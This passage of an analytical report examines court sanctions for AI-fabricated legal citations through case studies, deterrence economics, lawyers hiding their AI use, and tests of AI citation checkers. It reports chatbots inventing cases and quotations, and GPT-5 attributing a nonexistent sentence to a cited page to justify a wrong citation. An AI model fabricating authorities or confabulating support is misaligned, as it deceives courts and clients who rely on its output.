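Artigliere, a retired judge, and Hamilton, a law professor, think she went too far. Two of the three lawyers did not know anyone had used ChatGPT, and the motions stated the law correctly. They compare *Lacey v. State Farm*, in which lawyers at two large firms filed fake citations, corrected the two that the judge had asked about, and left others in. Those firms paid $31,000, and the judge did not name the lawyers. Artigliere and Hamilton propose that judges rate each case as high, medium or low on harm, culpability, the lawyer's response and the need for deterrence, and reserve career-threatening sanctions for cases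 with several high ratings. They also worry that severe orders will discourage lawyers from using useful tools.

These three lawyers probably needed less deterring. Butler Snow and outside investigators checked about 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabrications. The severe sanctions make sense mainly as a deterrent to lawyers elsewhere who sign their colleagues' work without reading the citations. Cranford is the best example, because he could have checked the added cases in less than an hour. A rule that spared him would give junior lawyers reason to think they needn't read a partner's edits.

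### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

The harshest result came in New York, against a lawyer who had not changed his conduct after repeated warnings. Steven Feldman (not the Feldman who reviewed Charlotin's cases) represented Affable Avenue, one of many companies that the toy maker Flycatcher was suing over trademarks. In June 2025 he filed a brief citing 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. A co-defendant's lawyer, Joel MacMull, emailed him a list of the errors. Feldman asked MacMull to check a revised draft and falsely claimed to have already informed the court.

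When the judge ordered him to explain, the lawyer answered with a letter that invoked the ancient libraries of Ashurbanipal and contained a false quotation from *Mata*, an earlier case about fake AI-generated citations that should have warned him. In July the judge told him that new technology did not excuse him from verifying his citations. On 8 August, two weeks before a hearing on possible sanctions, he submitted a brief that cited another nonexistent case.

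At the hearing in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, the lawyer said he had given up a research subscription because of its cost, found cases through Google and a cheaper service, and run the brief through three rounds of review by AI programs. He knew that a law library offered Westlaw and Lexis, but said he had not had time to go. Judge Failla did not believe much of this. She added that even if she had, he would still have broken Rule 11 by citing cases he had not read.

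On the illustrative figures, reading 60 cases at ten minutes each would have cost him $3,000. His drafts were almost certain to contain errors, so with a 50% chance of detection, checking would have been worthwhile if getting caught cost him more than $6,000. But he seems to have believed he was already checking when he asked one program to confirm another's output. The threat of sanctions cannot correct that belief unless the lawyer also learns what counts as checking.

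On 5 February 2026 Failla found that the lawyer had acted in bad faith. She struck his client's papers and entered a default judgment against the client. She considered whether he had acted deliberately, whom he had harmed, whether there was a pattern, whether he had corrected anything and whether he would do it again, and found that every factor weighed against him. She relied on an old Supreme Court ruling that clients are bound by what their lawyers do.

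Affable therefore lost its defence because of its lawyer's research, and that is harder to justify than anything that happened to Feldman. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) says the client's remedy is presumably a malpractice suit. If Affable sues and wins, an insurer may pay, so the heaviest part of the sanction may do little to the lawyer beyond raising his premiums and damaging his reputation.

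Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that the judge ordered Feldman himself to pay nearly $39,000 in fees to the lawyers who had uncovered the AI use. She noted that they had got the "runaround" when they tried to collect from him directly.

### Rule 11 between 1983 and 1993

American courts have tried heavier and more certain sanctions before. According to Rodriguez, judges rarely punished anyone under Rule 11 in its first forty years. Besides setting an objective test, the 1983 version required judges to sanction every violation they found and let them order the offender to pay the other side's fees. In 1993 the rule's drafters scaled back most of these changes, after complaints that the rule was harsh, discouraged novel arguments and led to many side disputes about sanctions.

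*The Use and Impact of Rule 11*, published in 1992 by Lawrence Marshall, Herbert Kritzer and Frances Zemans, reports a survey of lawyers in three federal circuits. Many said the rule had made them look into cases more carefully before filing. Some also said they had dropped claims or talked clients out of suing, including over claims they thought had some merit. Judges viewed the rule more favorably. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting from the 1993 amendments, cited a Federal Judicial Center survey in which about 80% of trial judges thought the rule had done good overall and should stay as it was, and 95% thought it had not held back the development of the law.

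The surveys are some of the better evidence that sanctions can change what lawyers do before they file. But they rely on lawyers' accounts of their own behavior, and few lawyers would tell a researcher that they had not become more careful. The judges could not see the claims that nobody brought.

Chilling is less of a concern with invented cases than it was with daring claims, but side disputes over sanctions have already returned. Failla wrote 33 pages about one lawyer's citations and then had to deal with the fees.

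### Certainty, severity and speed

Rodriguez relies on a standard account in which deterrence depends on how certain, severe and swift the punishment is. In the calculation for an unread brief, certainty and severity are interchangeable, because doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the loss.

Daniel Nagin reviewed research on crime in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters much more reliably than the severity of the sentence. Most of that research concerns police and prisons, and lawyers may weigh risks more calmly than burglars do. Tax is a closer comparison. Henrik Kleven and colleagues, in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), described an experiment in which the Danish authorities sent randomly chosen taxpayers letters threatening an audit. The letters raised the chance of detection but left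 the penalty unchanged, and those taxpayers then reported more of the income that the authorities could not easily verify.

Judges do not reliably catch false citations. In *Lacey*, the judge admitted that the fake authorities had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, until he looked them up. In the Georgia divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam*, the trial judge signed an order, drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on nonexistent cases. Only the appeals court caught the error, and it imposed a $2,500 penalty.

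Judges have begun to put pressure on opposing lawyers, who are best placed to notice AI fabrications. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* reports that in at least two cases judges refused fees or other relief to lawyers who had failed to point out an opponent's fabrications. Rodriguez expects his proposed fee awards to encourage opponents to look for fabrications by rewarding them. The awards would make sanctions both more severe and more certain, and judges may support the idea. Rodriguez cites a 2005 survey in which 55% of federal trial judges thought that Rule 11 should compensate as well as deter.

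Courts need to sanction quickly when a lawyer keeps filing false citations. Judge Manasco sanctioned the *Johnson* lawyers eleven weeks after the first false motion. Judge Failla took more than seven months, partly because she wanted to hear Feldman in person and warn him properly. Due process requires notice and a chance to answer, so she could not have fined him before his reply of 11 July. But she could have fined him later that month, before his third set of false citations in August, and left the harder questions for the hearing.

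Smaller sanctions can also be enough if errors are more likely to be caught. If someone looked up every citation on the day of filing, the loss needed to make checking worthwhile in the illustrative case would fall from $10,000 to $5,000, the amount Judge Castel imposed in 2023.

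## Do sanctions make lawyers hide their use of AI?

A lawyer can lower her expected penalty by checking her citations, but also by making her errors or her use of AI harder to discover. If she drafts with a chatbot, she may hide that she used AI at all, which breaks no rule in most courts. If she discovers a false citation after filing, she may hide the error. If a judge has already found the error, she may hide that it came from AI. Heavier penalties affect these three kinds of concealment differently.

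### Paying to stay uncaught

Economists who model law enforcement have often assumed that only the authorities influence the chance of detection. In *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (1990), Arun Malik assumed that offenders could spend money to reduce that chance. Higher fines encourage more of this spending, so Malik concluded that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one.

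Suppose, with hypothetical figures, that a lawyer discovers after filing that her brief cites a nonexistent case, and there is a 50% chance that someone will notice. She could spend $1,000 worth of her time filing an amended brief that drops the case without comment, which would cut the chance to 20%. If the penalty is $3,000, doing nothing costs her $1,500 on average and amending costs $1,600, so she does nothing. If the penalty is $10,000, doing nothing costs $5,000 and amending costs $3,000, so she amends. The higher penalty leads her to hide the error, and her expected loss only doubles although the penalty more than triples.

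This also means that the discount for confessing has to be larger. Under Kaplow and Shavell's rule, a lawyer who faces a 50% chance of a $10,000 penalty should pay $5,000 if she reports herself. But she can limit her loss to $3,000 by amending quietly, so she will confess only if confessing costs less than that.

Judges could instead punish the concealment itself. Chris Sanchirico argued in *Detection Avoidance* (2006) that this discourages hiding, but also gives people who have already hidden something more reason to keep it hidden.

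Strict responsibility gives careful lawyers a reason to hide errors that a negligence rule would excuse. A lawyer who read every case carefully and still misdescribed one can report the mistake under a negligence rule with little fear of a penalty. Under strict responsibility she would be penalised anyway, so she has the same reason to keep quiet as a careless lawyer. The effect is strongest when penalties are high, judges give no credit for reporting, and the error is hard to spot, as misrepresentations are.

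Under strict responsibility, a lawyer who signs a filing answers for a false citation whoever or whatever produced it, so she has no legal reason to lie about its source. Under a rule based on fault she does have one, since a more sympathetic story may excuse her.

### Couvrette v. Wisnovsky

The best-documented attempt to delete evidence of AI use ended in the largest American penalty on lawyers for AI errors. Joanne Couvrette sued two of her brothers for control of the family's winery and sought $12 million, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. Her lawyer, Stephen Brigandi of San Diego, whose son was dating her daughter, worked for free.

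Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026) describes the sequence of events, based on the judge's orders. Brigandi's first brief, in January 2025, cited two nonexistent cases. On 4 April he filed a second brief with seven more. The same day, the defendants pointed out the first two and suggested that AI had hallucinated them. Three weeks later he filed a notice of corrections that left the false passages unchanged. In May he filed a third brief with six more invented cases.

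The defendants asked for sanctions on 23 May. Three days later Brigandi filed amended briefs that left out the invented cases and quotations. He kept the statements of law they had supported but cited no authority for them. In one place he removed only the quotation marks around an invented passage. Judge Mark Clarke wrote, "Rather than a correction, Mr. Brigandi attempted a coverup. He failed at both."

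The two lawyers on Couvrette's side owe $110,204.38 between them. Brigandi owes $95,998.72, which is the $15,500 fine plus 85% of the defendants' legal fees. Timothy Murphy, the local counsel, owes the other $14,205.66. He signed none of the briefs, but the judge found that he had wilfully exercised no oversight.

The cover-up added nothing to the fine, which Clarke took from Oregon's schedule. The fees, which make up 86% of the total, include the cost of arguing about sanctions, much of which an early admission might have saved. Clarke added the fees because "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living", and a lawyer who knew the fine for each fake might decide it was worth paying. He dismissed the claims partly because neither Brigandi nor Couvrette answered the defendants' evidence that she had probably used the AI herself.

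Brigandi removed the fakes only after the defendants had asked for sanctions, so the threat seems to have prompted deletions but not candour. This is an odd example of rational concealment, though, because deleting the fakes could not hide them from defendants who had already read the original briefs and listed them.

### Corrections without an explanation

Other lawyers have been less open about their errors. In *Williams v. Honl*, the appellant's side read the opponent's brief and then asked to replace its own. The Oregon Court of Appeals noted that the motion described the new brief as correcting "the legal standard and citations" without explaining what had gone wrong. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that the lawyer in *Doiban* knew about the fakes and did nothing for seven months, until the judges questioned him in person.

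These attempts are public because they failed. A successful one leaves no ruling for Charlotin to list, so his database cannot show how often concealment succeeds or whether lawyers have concealed more errors as penalties have risen.

When lawyers quietly amend a brief to remove a fake citation, the change leaves a trace in the court file. A researcher could collect the correction notices and replacement briefs filed in several courts and look up every citation the lawyers removed. If a removed case never existed, the accompanying notice would show whether the lawyer had admitted it was fake. Comparing the courts' filings before and after a well-publicised sanction would give some idea whether penalties lead to more unexplained deletions. The study would still miss fakes that lawyers never noticed and those in cases that settled before the brief was corrected.

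### Eighteen explanations

Once a judge has found a false citation, the lawyer can hide only how it got there. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* collected lawyers' explanations. Its reporters started from Charlotin's list, which then held just over 410 cases, and obtained court records from dozens of them in which a lawyer had formally explained or apologised. They also contacted sanctioned lawyers, but very few replied.

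The lawyers most often blamed their assistants, but they also blamed deadlines, illness, bereavement and internet failures. An Indiana lawyer had three days to file and gave the brief to a paralegal. A New York lawyer admitted using an AI tool for early research, but also cited vertigo and said malware had affected his office computers. A Texas lawyer blamed his email, his assistant's absence and a law clerk, and submitted a $480 invoice for computer repairs that included fixing the default fonts.

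Most of these lawyers admitted that an AI tool had produced the errors and disputed whose carelessness had let them through. Some of their accounts are probably true, since assistants do use chatbots. But the collection leaves out lawyers who never explained themselves, and it cannot show how many of the excuses were false. Some excuses have been false, such as that of Zachariah Crabill, whom Colorado suspended in 2023 and who had blamed an intern.

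Some lawyers flatly deny using AI. WYSU (2026) describes a lawyer who told a panel of justices that he had not used AI and had mistakenly uploaded a working draft from a computer that later malfunctioned. The justices were unconvinced and referred him for discipline.

### Ko v. Li

Jisuh Lee, a Toronto lawyer who practises alone, blamed a law student for errors in a court filing, although she had no student working for her. In May 2025 she had argued a motion in *Ko v. Li* using a factum (a written argument) that linked to four cases. According to Thiele (2026), in *Lawyer receives 6-month suspension for misuse of artificial intelligence*, three of the cases did not exist and the fourth had reached the opposite result from what she described. Ontario already required lawyers to state in every factum that they were satisfied their authorities were authentic (Sookman, 2025).

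Justice Frederick Myers asked Lee whether she had used ChatGPT. She said that she had not and that her office did not normally use it. He ordered her to show why he should not hold her in contempt. She then wrote that a student had prepared the factum with AI, apologised and promised to take training. Myers accepted this and ended the contempt process, finding that it had already served its purposes.

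The Law Society of Ontario, which regulates the province's lawyers, had opened its own investigation. Its investigator asked for the names of the staff involved. Lee refused until the Law Society reminded her that she had to answer, and then admitted that she had prepared the factum herself. She had not employed a law student since the summer of 2024.

In September she wrote to Myers, unprompted, to admit the lie. She said she had misled the court "out of fear of the potential consequences and sheer embarrassment", according to Law Times' *Toronto lawyer faces criminal contempt proceedings after admitting to misleading court*. Myers referred her case to Ontario's attorney general, whose lawyers argue that both the unchecked citations and the lies amounted to criminal contempt.

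In July 2026 the Law Society Tribunal suspended her licence for six months, the penalty she and the Law Society had jointly proposed, and ordered her to pay $10,000. Mach (2026) reports in *'Out of character'* that the tribunal was "extremely troubled" by the lies and only "concerned" about the citations. The contempt case was still open.

Lee said she lied partly because she feared punishment. But that fear cannot fully explain her lies, because she told the first one in answer to a direct question in open court, before the judge had threatened her with contempt. She also had a reputation to protect after a 30-year career without any discipline, whatever the penalty was. By the time the investigator called, she had her lies to the judge to cover up as well, which is the effect Sanchirico described.

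The case also shows how rewarding candour can go wrong. Myers was lenient in May because he believed a false apology. He had no means of testing it, whereas the regulator could demand names.

### A denial the judge could not test

Myers faced the problem again in March 2026. Khalid Parvaiz had filed a factum that cited real cases correctly but included seven quotations that do not appear in them. He had also left out the required statement about authenticity. In a letter, Parvaiz took full responsibility, denied using AI and attributed the errors to misreading the cases.

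In *Kapahi Real Estate Inc. v. Elite Real Estate Club of Toronto Inc*, Myers (2026) could not understand how misreading a case could produce one quotation that is not in it, let alone seven. He thought AI was the most obvious explanation but made no finding. He wrote that a judge in a show-cause proceeding cannot investigate computer metadata and online histories, or cross-examine the lawyer as a prosecutor would. He referred the matter to the Law Society.

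Myers also explained why he was not referring Parvaiz's case to the attorney general, as he had Lee's. He had referred Lee only after she admitted in writing that she had been untruthful, and the facts about Parvaiz were unclear. This distinction is reasonable, because a prosecutor needs evidence and Parvaiz may be telling the truth. But a lawyer comparing the two cases will notice that Lee faced a criminal proceeding after confessing in writing, while Parvaiz, whose denial was unproven, did not. WeirFoulds' *The Saga of Ko v. Li* (2025) quotes Myers as saying that Lee's "insistence on confessing" left him in a "procedural quandary", so he appointed a defence lawyer to advise the court on how to proceed fairly.

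### The tool nobody names

In October 2026 Vaquill counted what Charlotin had been able to record about the AI tool in the 587 American entries involving lawyers.

| Entry in the tool field | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Implied" | 321 | 55% |
| "Unidentified" | 145 | 25% |
| A named tool | 117 | 20% |

Of the entries where the field names a tool, about 57 name ChatGPT, 14 name Claude, and 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel.

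The missing tool names could have several innocent causes, so they are not a reliable measure of concealment. Judges who think the source is irrelevant have little reason to ask about it. Signers may not know what a colleague used, as in *LNU v. Blanche*, and a judge may leave the name out of the order. In four cases out of five, the public record doesn't name the tool, so firms can't learn from it which ones to be wary of. A study of which products cause the most trouble would have to rely on the remaining fifth, and lawyers who volunteer the name of a tool may not be typical.

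### Whether a denial gains anything

The Ninth Circuit judges in *LNU* thought denials pointless, because a false citation breaks the rules whatever produced it.

In July 2026, after the judge had ordered him to explain why he had not paid the fine, Brigandi made his latest filing, which asked the court to cancel the sanctions and said that he had never used AI. Even if that is true, it does not help him much, because Clarke had sanctioned him for filing nonexistent cases, not for using AI.

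But admitting AI use can have consequences beyond the violation itself. In a court with a disclosure order, the admission may prove that the lawyer also broke that order. At a firm that forbids AI, the lawyer may lose their job. The admission also attracts attention that an ordinary mistake would not, since Charlotin's list and the warning labels on Westlaw and Lexis cover only suspected AI errors. A Hawaii lawyer sanctioned $100 over one AI-generated case told 404 Media that a news report had made the matter notorious locally and that an opposing lawyer had brought it up in court. The Hawaii lawyer believed that nearly every lawyer uses AI to some degree and that it becomes a problem only if they get caught.

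Some typing mistakes break no rule, so a lawyer gains something by passing off a fake citation as a typing mistake. The lawyers in *LNU* might have succeeded if their replacement cases had been more plausible.

Attitudes to AI drafting are also unsettled. Carla Wale, who directs the law library at the University of Washington, said she saw no consensus beyond the duty to make sure the work is correct (Michigan Public, *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, 2026). As long as some judges disapprove of AI-drafted briefs even when the citations are right, lawyers have a reason to deny using AI. The Ninth Circuit's argument is therefore strongest in courts that treat AI like any other drafting aid.

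### Workers who keep quiet

People hide their use of AI even in many jobs where no judge sees their work. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Among employees, 57% said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its work as their own. In Microsoft and LinkedIn's *2024 Work Trend Index*, a survey of 31,000 people in 31 countries, 52% of those who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks.

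There seems to be no comparable survey of lawyers. Even if one found that 57% of them hid their AI use, that alone would not show that court sanctions were the cause, since other workers do the same without facing such sanctions. Researchers would need to know whether lawyers hide it more than accountants or consultants do, or more in districts where judges impose harsh sanctions.

Experiments suggest that lawyers may hide their use of AI for a reason that has little to do with punishment, because disclosing it makes people trust them less. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found this loss of trust consistently in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Datbot, an AI vendor, puts the fall in trust at 18% among investors judging an advertiser and 20% among clients of graphic designers, although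 the work was the same.

According to the abstract of Schilke and Reimann's paper, trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, though it fell less among people who liked technology or thought AI accurate. A court rule that forces lawyers to disclose would therefore not by itself protect them from suspicion. The experiments did not test judges, who may react differently to a brief whose citations they can look up.

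Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the person admitted it. That gives people some reason to be open, but only if exposure is likely. If exposure reduced trust twice as much as disclosure, people who stayed silent would lose less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure was below one half. For a lawyer whose brief contains no errors, that chance is close to zero. According to the University of Arizona, the researchers say it is unclear whether the loss of trust will fade as AI becomes more common.

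### What firm bans do

A law firm that bans AI, or requires permission for it, gives its lawyers a reason to hide their use of it from colleagues, who may be the last people able to catch an error before filing. Neither David Bernstein at Buchalter nor Matthew Reeves at Butler Snow told the colleagues on his case about using a chatbot. If either had, somebody might have looked up the new citations. But neither firm had banned AI outright, and a lawyer in a hurry might have kept quiet even without a policy.

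A ban can also fail without anyone deliberately defying it. ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases* reports that the office in *Doiban* had used AI to outline the arguments despite its policy. After finding little support on Westlaw and Lexis, the staff turned to the search engine that led them to the fake cases, which they apparently believed were real. In *LNU* the ban also gave the lawyers an excuse for ruling out AI.

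These are all firms whose errors came to light, and nobody has counted the firms where a ban has kept chatbots out of briefs. The Melbourne survey gives some reason to doubt that bans work, since almost half of the employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies.

After his clerk's brief went wrong, the Texas lawyer in 404 Media's collection forbade his staff to use AI at all and began requiring them to give him a printout of every case they cite, with the passage they rely on highlighted. The ban works only if his staff obey it and can recognise AI output. The printouts would expose an invented case even if nobody admitted where it came from.

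## Who can catch the error, and what checking costs

If the Texas lawyer's printouts fail to stop an invented case, the opposing lawyer can still catch it, then the judge, and increasingly software. Any of them could do so in a minute or two, yet in several recent disputes neither the opponent nor the trial judge checked.

### Opponents who miss the fakes

Sylvia Noland lost a lawsuit over unpaid wages and commissions and appealed. Her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, had ChatGPT "enhance" his drafts, ran the results through other AI programs to look for errors, and filed the briefs without reading them. In *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), the California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 quotations in his opening brief were fabricated.

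The defendants' lawyers answered that brief, apparently without noticing the fabrications. The judges found them and ordered Mostafavi to explain. They made him pay $10,000 to the court, a sum they called conservative because he had not meant to deceive anyone and had expressed remorse. The judges considered the appeal frivolous but refused the defendants' request that he pay all their fees for it. The defendants had not alerted the court to the fakes and seemed to have learned of them only from its order, and they had not submitted a statement of their fees. The judges could easily have asked for the missing figures, so the failure to alert the court probably mattered more.

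LawSites' *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) suggests that this may be the first decision to touch on whether lawyers must detect and report an opponent's fake citations. Two months later, a Minneapolis judge went further in *Nuvola v. Wright*. According to the ABA Journal, the judge called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not looked up his opponent's citations, which did not exist. The judge wrote that the court "should not be left as the last line of defense" and that lawyers must do a basic check of the citations in each other's briefs. But the judge did not sanction the lawyer, because he had cited no fake cases himself. Federal judges in northern Mississippi and on the Seventh Circuit have since criticised opposing lawyers in similar terms.

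So far, a lawyer who misses an opponent's fakes risks a scolding and, as Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* warns, the loss of a fee award. California courts can still award fees. California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026) reported that in August 2026 another appeal panel ordered a married couple without a lawyer to pay their opponents' fees over nonexistent authorities and fabricated quotations.

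### A fake case in a real court order

Joan Pablo Torres Campos asked a San Diego family court for shared custody of a dog, Kyra, that lived with his former partner, Leslie Munoz. A friend had sent Munoz a Reddit article about pet custody by a blogger and animal rescuer, who described a nonexistent case, *Marriage of Twigg*, as a "watershed" California decision. The appeal judges' March 2026 opinion, reprinted in the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, describes how the citation passed from that article into the family court's own order.

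Munoz cited *Twigg* in a written statement to the court. Her cousin Roxanne Bonar, who represented her for free, cited it in a letter to Torres's lawyer, along with a false citation to *Marriage of Teegarden*. Torres's side replied to Munoz's statement without pointing out that *Twigg* was fictitious. After the hearing, the commissioner (a court officer acting as judge) told Torres's lawyer to draft the ruling against Torres. The lawyer included both cases, and the commissioner signed the ruling.

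Torres appealed, and Bonar cited the two cases again. His side did not say they were invented until its second motion to revive the appeal, which the judges had dismissed because he had filed no opening brief. Bonar called the accusation baseless and accused the other lawyer of incompetence. She also supplied two more citations and a decision date for *Twigg*, all false. Months later, she conceded that they may have come from AI tools.

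Bonar said she had assumed the court had already vetted the citations because they were in its record. Mixon (2026), in *Citation Laundering*, describes this as a way for fake cases to gain legitimacy by passing through real legal documents. This fake citation was easy to expose because the volume and page given for *Twigg* lead to a criminal case.

The judges fined Bonar $5,000. They agreed with Torres that a court abuses its discretion when it relies on fictional cases, which is ordinarily a reason to reverse. But they held that he had forfeited the argument, or lost the right to raise it on appeal, because his own lawyer had drafted the order and never objected to the citations. The forfeiture rule encourages parties to object while the trial judge can still fix a mistake, and it stops them from saving an objection in case they lose. The judges could have overlooked the forfeiture, but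 thought that this would excuse his lawyer's failure to verify what she submitted. Torres's other argument failed because he had supplied no record of the hearing, so the order remained in force even though it cited only fictional cases.

### Whether the innocent side should pay

Thomas Wilkinson, who sits on the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that sanctioning lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be "somewhat of a slippery slope". Those lawyers signed nothing false, and their clients pay for any checking. In the past, he said, a lawyer might look up an opponent's citation only if it seemed odd or supported an unusual point. April Dawson, a law professor who tracks these decisions, argues that zealous representation already includes reading the cases the other side relies on.

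Dawson is right about the cases that matter to the dispute. Using the earlier figures for an unread brief, reading an opponent's 20 cases costs $1,000 of a lawyer's time, but checking that they exist costs about $100. A duty only to check that cases exist would be cheap for most lawyers. It would be harder on people without lawyers, who may have no good database and would be working unpaid because somebody else trusted a chatbot.

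The court in *Noland* could more easily justify refusing some of the defendants' costs than others. Their lawyers never looked for the invented quotations, so they had no time spent on that to be repaid. But the defendants also had to answer a frivolous appeal, which would have cost them the same whether or not their lawyers spotted the fakes. The refusal left the clients with that bill, and Mostafavi paid less because his opponents had been careless. Judges could avoid this by first deciding what the offender should pay, then ordering him to pay the court any part that the opponent does not deserve.

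Torres's lawyer was not innocent, because she put the fake cases into the order herself. The word fits Torres better, yet he lost his strongest argument and the judges did not sanction her. The judges could have sent the case back for a new order without the false authorities, as Georgia's appeal judges have done with the same problem.

### Judges who sign false citations

Trial judges often have one side's lawyer draft their orders, so false citations can easily end up in a court's ruling. This happened in a Georgia divorce case, in an order denying the wife's request to reopen the divorce for lack of proper notice. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Court of Appeals of Georgia vacated that order and sent the case back for a new hearing. Mealey's *Georgia Court Imposes $2,500 Sanction After Fake Cites In Briefing* (2025) reports two fake citations in the order and 12 in a response brief, plus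 another citation that misstated the law on recovering legal fees for an appeal.

Less than 11 weeks after the *Shahid* ruling of 30 June 2025, another Georgia trial judge signed an order with the same defect, in a murder case. Hannah Payne is serving life in prison for chasing down and shooting a driver who had left the scene of a collision. She asked for a new trial, and the prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, used AI to draft both the state's brief opposing the request and the order denying it.

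When the case reached the state's highest court, Chief Justice Nels Peterson told Leslie that at least five of the cases she cited did not exist and at least five more did not support the points they were cited for (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). She replied that she did not believe the citations had been in the version she submitted, and that somebody had revised it. A week after the justices ordered a written explanation, she admitted using AI without verifying the results. She also identified 12 more bad authorities in her trial court brief and withdrew nine from her appeal brief.

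In *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026), the Supreme Court of Georgia suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months and required 12 extra hours of training. It also admonished the district attorney's office, though two justices objected to this because the district attorney had apologised, disciplined Leslie and promised new policies. The court cancelled the trial judge's order and told the judge to issue another, which neither side's lawyer may draft. It had not yet considered whether Payne deserves a new trial, so she must wait for a second ruling before she can appeal on the merits.

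The judges who heard the murder and pet-custody appeals did not sanction the people who had signed the orders. The commissioner in the dog case is now a Superior Court judge, according to the Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations*. In *Payne*, the justices noted that their ruling did not limit proceedings by other bodies, including the Judicial Qualifications Commission, which handles complaints about Georgia's judges. A trial judge who signs an order containing a false citation therefore mostly risks embarrassment and having to redo the work, while the parties face the delay.

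Some judges and their staff have also made AI errors, and Demir notes that Charlotin's list includes judges' orders. Under a California standard in effect since September 2025, judges who use generative AI should take "reasonable steps" to verify its output and correct anything false. Eight days after the *Campos* opinion, the appeal judges added a note saying that this standard seems to cover only judges and staff who use AI themselves. They thought it "equally important" for other judges and staff to verify the citations in orders that lawyers submit, and recommended new rules. Even then, judges would face a lighter duty than lawyers, because the standard for judges calls only for reasonable steps, while the *Noland* judges require a lawyer to have personally read every case cited.

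### Why existence is cheap to check and support is not

To check whether a case exists, a program looks up the volume and page in a database and compares the case name there with the one in the brief. *Twigg* fails this test at once. The main difficulty is that free databases are incomplete. *Who Checks the Citations?* reports a test that included 132 genuine citations missing from CourtListener, a large free collection of American decisions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them as false, and OpenAI's GPT-5 flagged 25%. Paid services cover more but can charge up to $100 a search. Canada has a free database with nearly every decision since 2001, so anyone there can do this check.

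Support is harder to confirm because the checker has to find the relevant passage, work out what the brief claims, and judge whether the passage supports that claim. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, explains that legal arguments often proceed by analogy, and that two passages can discuss the same doctrine while supporting different conclusions. People find this difficult too. When three legal analysts with litigation experience judged the same 20 citations for Verma, they disagreed on three.

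### How well software does

*Who Checks the Citations?*, a paper by Princeton researchers, tests how well AI models find false citations in 1,300 excerpts. The researchers took 1,000 from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots were common, and planted errors in half of them. The errors were nonexistent cases, real citations with the wrong case name, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstated holdings (a holding is what a court decided). The other 300 were AI-written descriptions of holdings. The researchers checked these by hand and found that most were wrong.

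Five models then searched legal databases and the web, taking up to 30 steps for each excerpt. GPT-5 caught the most errors, 84%, compared with 58% without search tools. It found 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misstated holdings, but only 53% of the wrong page numbers. Free databases often lack page numbers. For every 100 real errors, GPT-5 also wrongly flagged about 120 other items. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the newer Opus 4.8 model, caught only 63 of every 100 errors but raised about 20 false alarms.

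Verma tested support more directly. Each of 14 model configurations received a passage from an opinion or brief and the text of the page it cited, and had to judge whether the page supported the passage. Verma had altered some of the citations by swapping in an unrelated case, swapping in another case cited in the same document, or changing only the page number. The table shows some of the results for court opinions.

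| Model | Unrelated case caught | Related case caught | Wrong page caught | Correct citations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |

All the models did better on briefs, where they caught between 52% and 83% of the wrong pages. Citing the wrong page of the right case is a less serious error than citing a case for something it never decided, so these figures probably understate how well the models would catch the errors that judges punish. In one example, a passage quoted a court's statement that judges must read financial statements in context, but Verma had changed the citation to a page about competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and, in its explanation,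 attributed to that page a sentence that does not appear there.

In about two thirds of GPT-5's misses, its explanation included a claim of this kind. Where the passage contained a quotation, the quoted words were missing from the cited page 92% of the time, which an ordinary text search would have revealed. Telling the models to look for the quoted words raised their scores on wrong pages in court opinions by 10 to 28 percentage points, but they also flagged more citations that were correct.

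Demir tested how models available in October 2026 respond when the right authority is missing. For each of 5,314 passages from American court opinions, the model had to choose which of several summaries states what the cited case decided. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the correct summary with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". The chatbot-style models often chose a summary anyway. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 38% of the time, GPT-6 Luna 67% and Claude Haiku 5.5 81%.

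Jev, the most cautious model, is a "decision model", which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. It chose a wrong summary in 30% of these passages, but rejected the right one in 26% of the passages that had one. Combining two models worked better. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a second decision model agreed, wrong answers fell from 18% to 9% of all passages, but the share of passages needlessly sent to a person for review rose from 3% to 13%. Demir chose inexpensive models and ran the chatbots with little reasoning, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better.

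### What a software check costs

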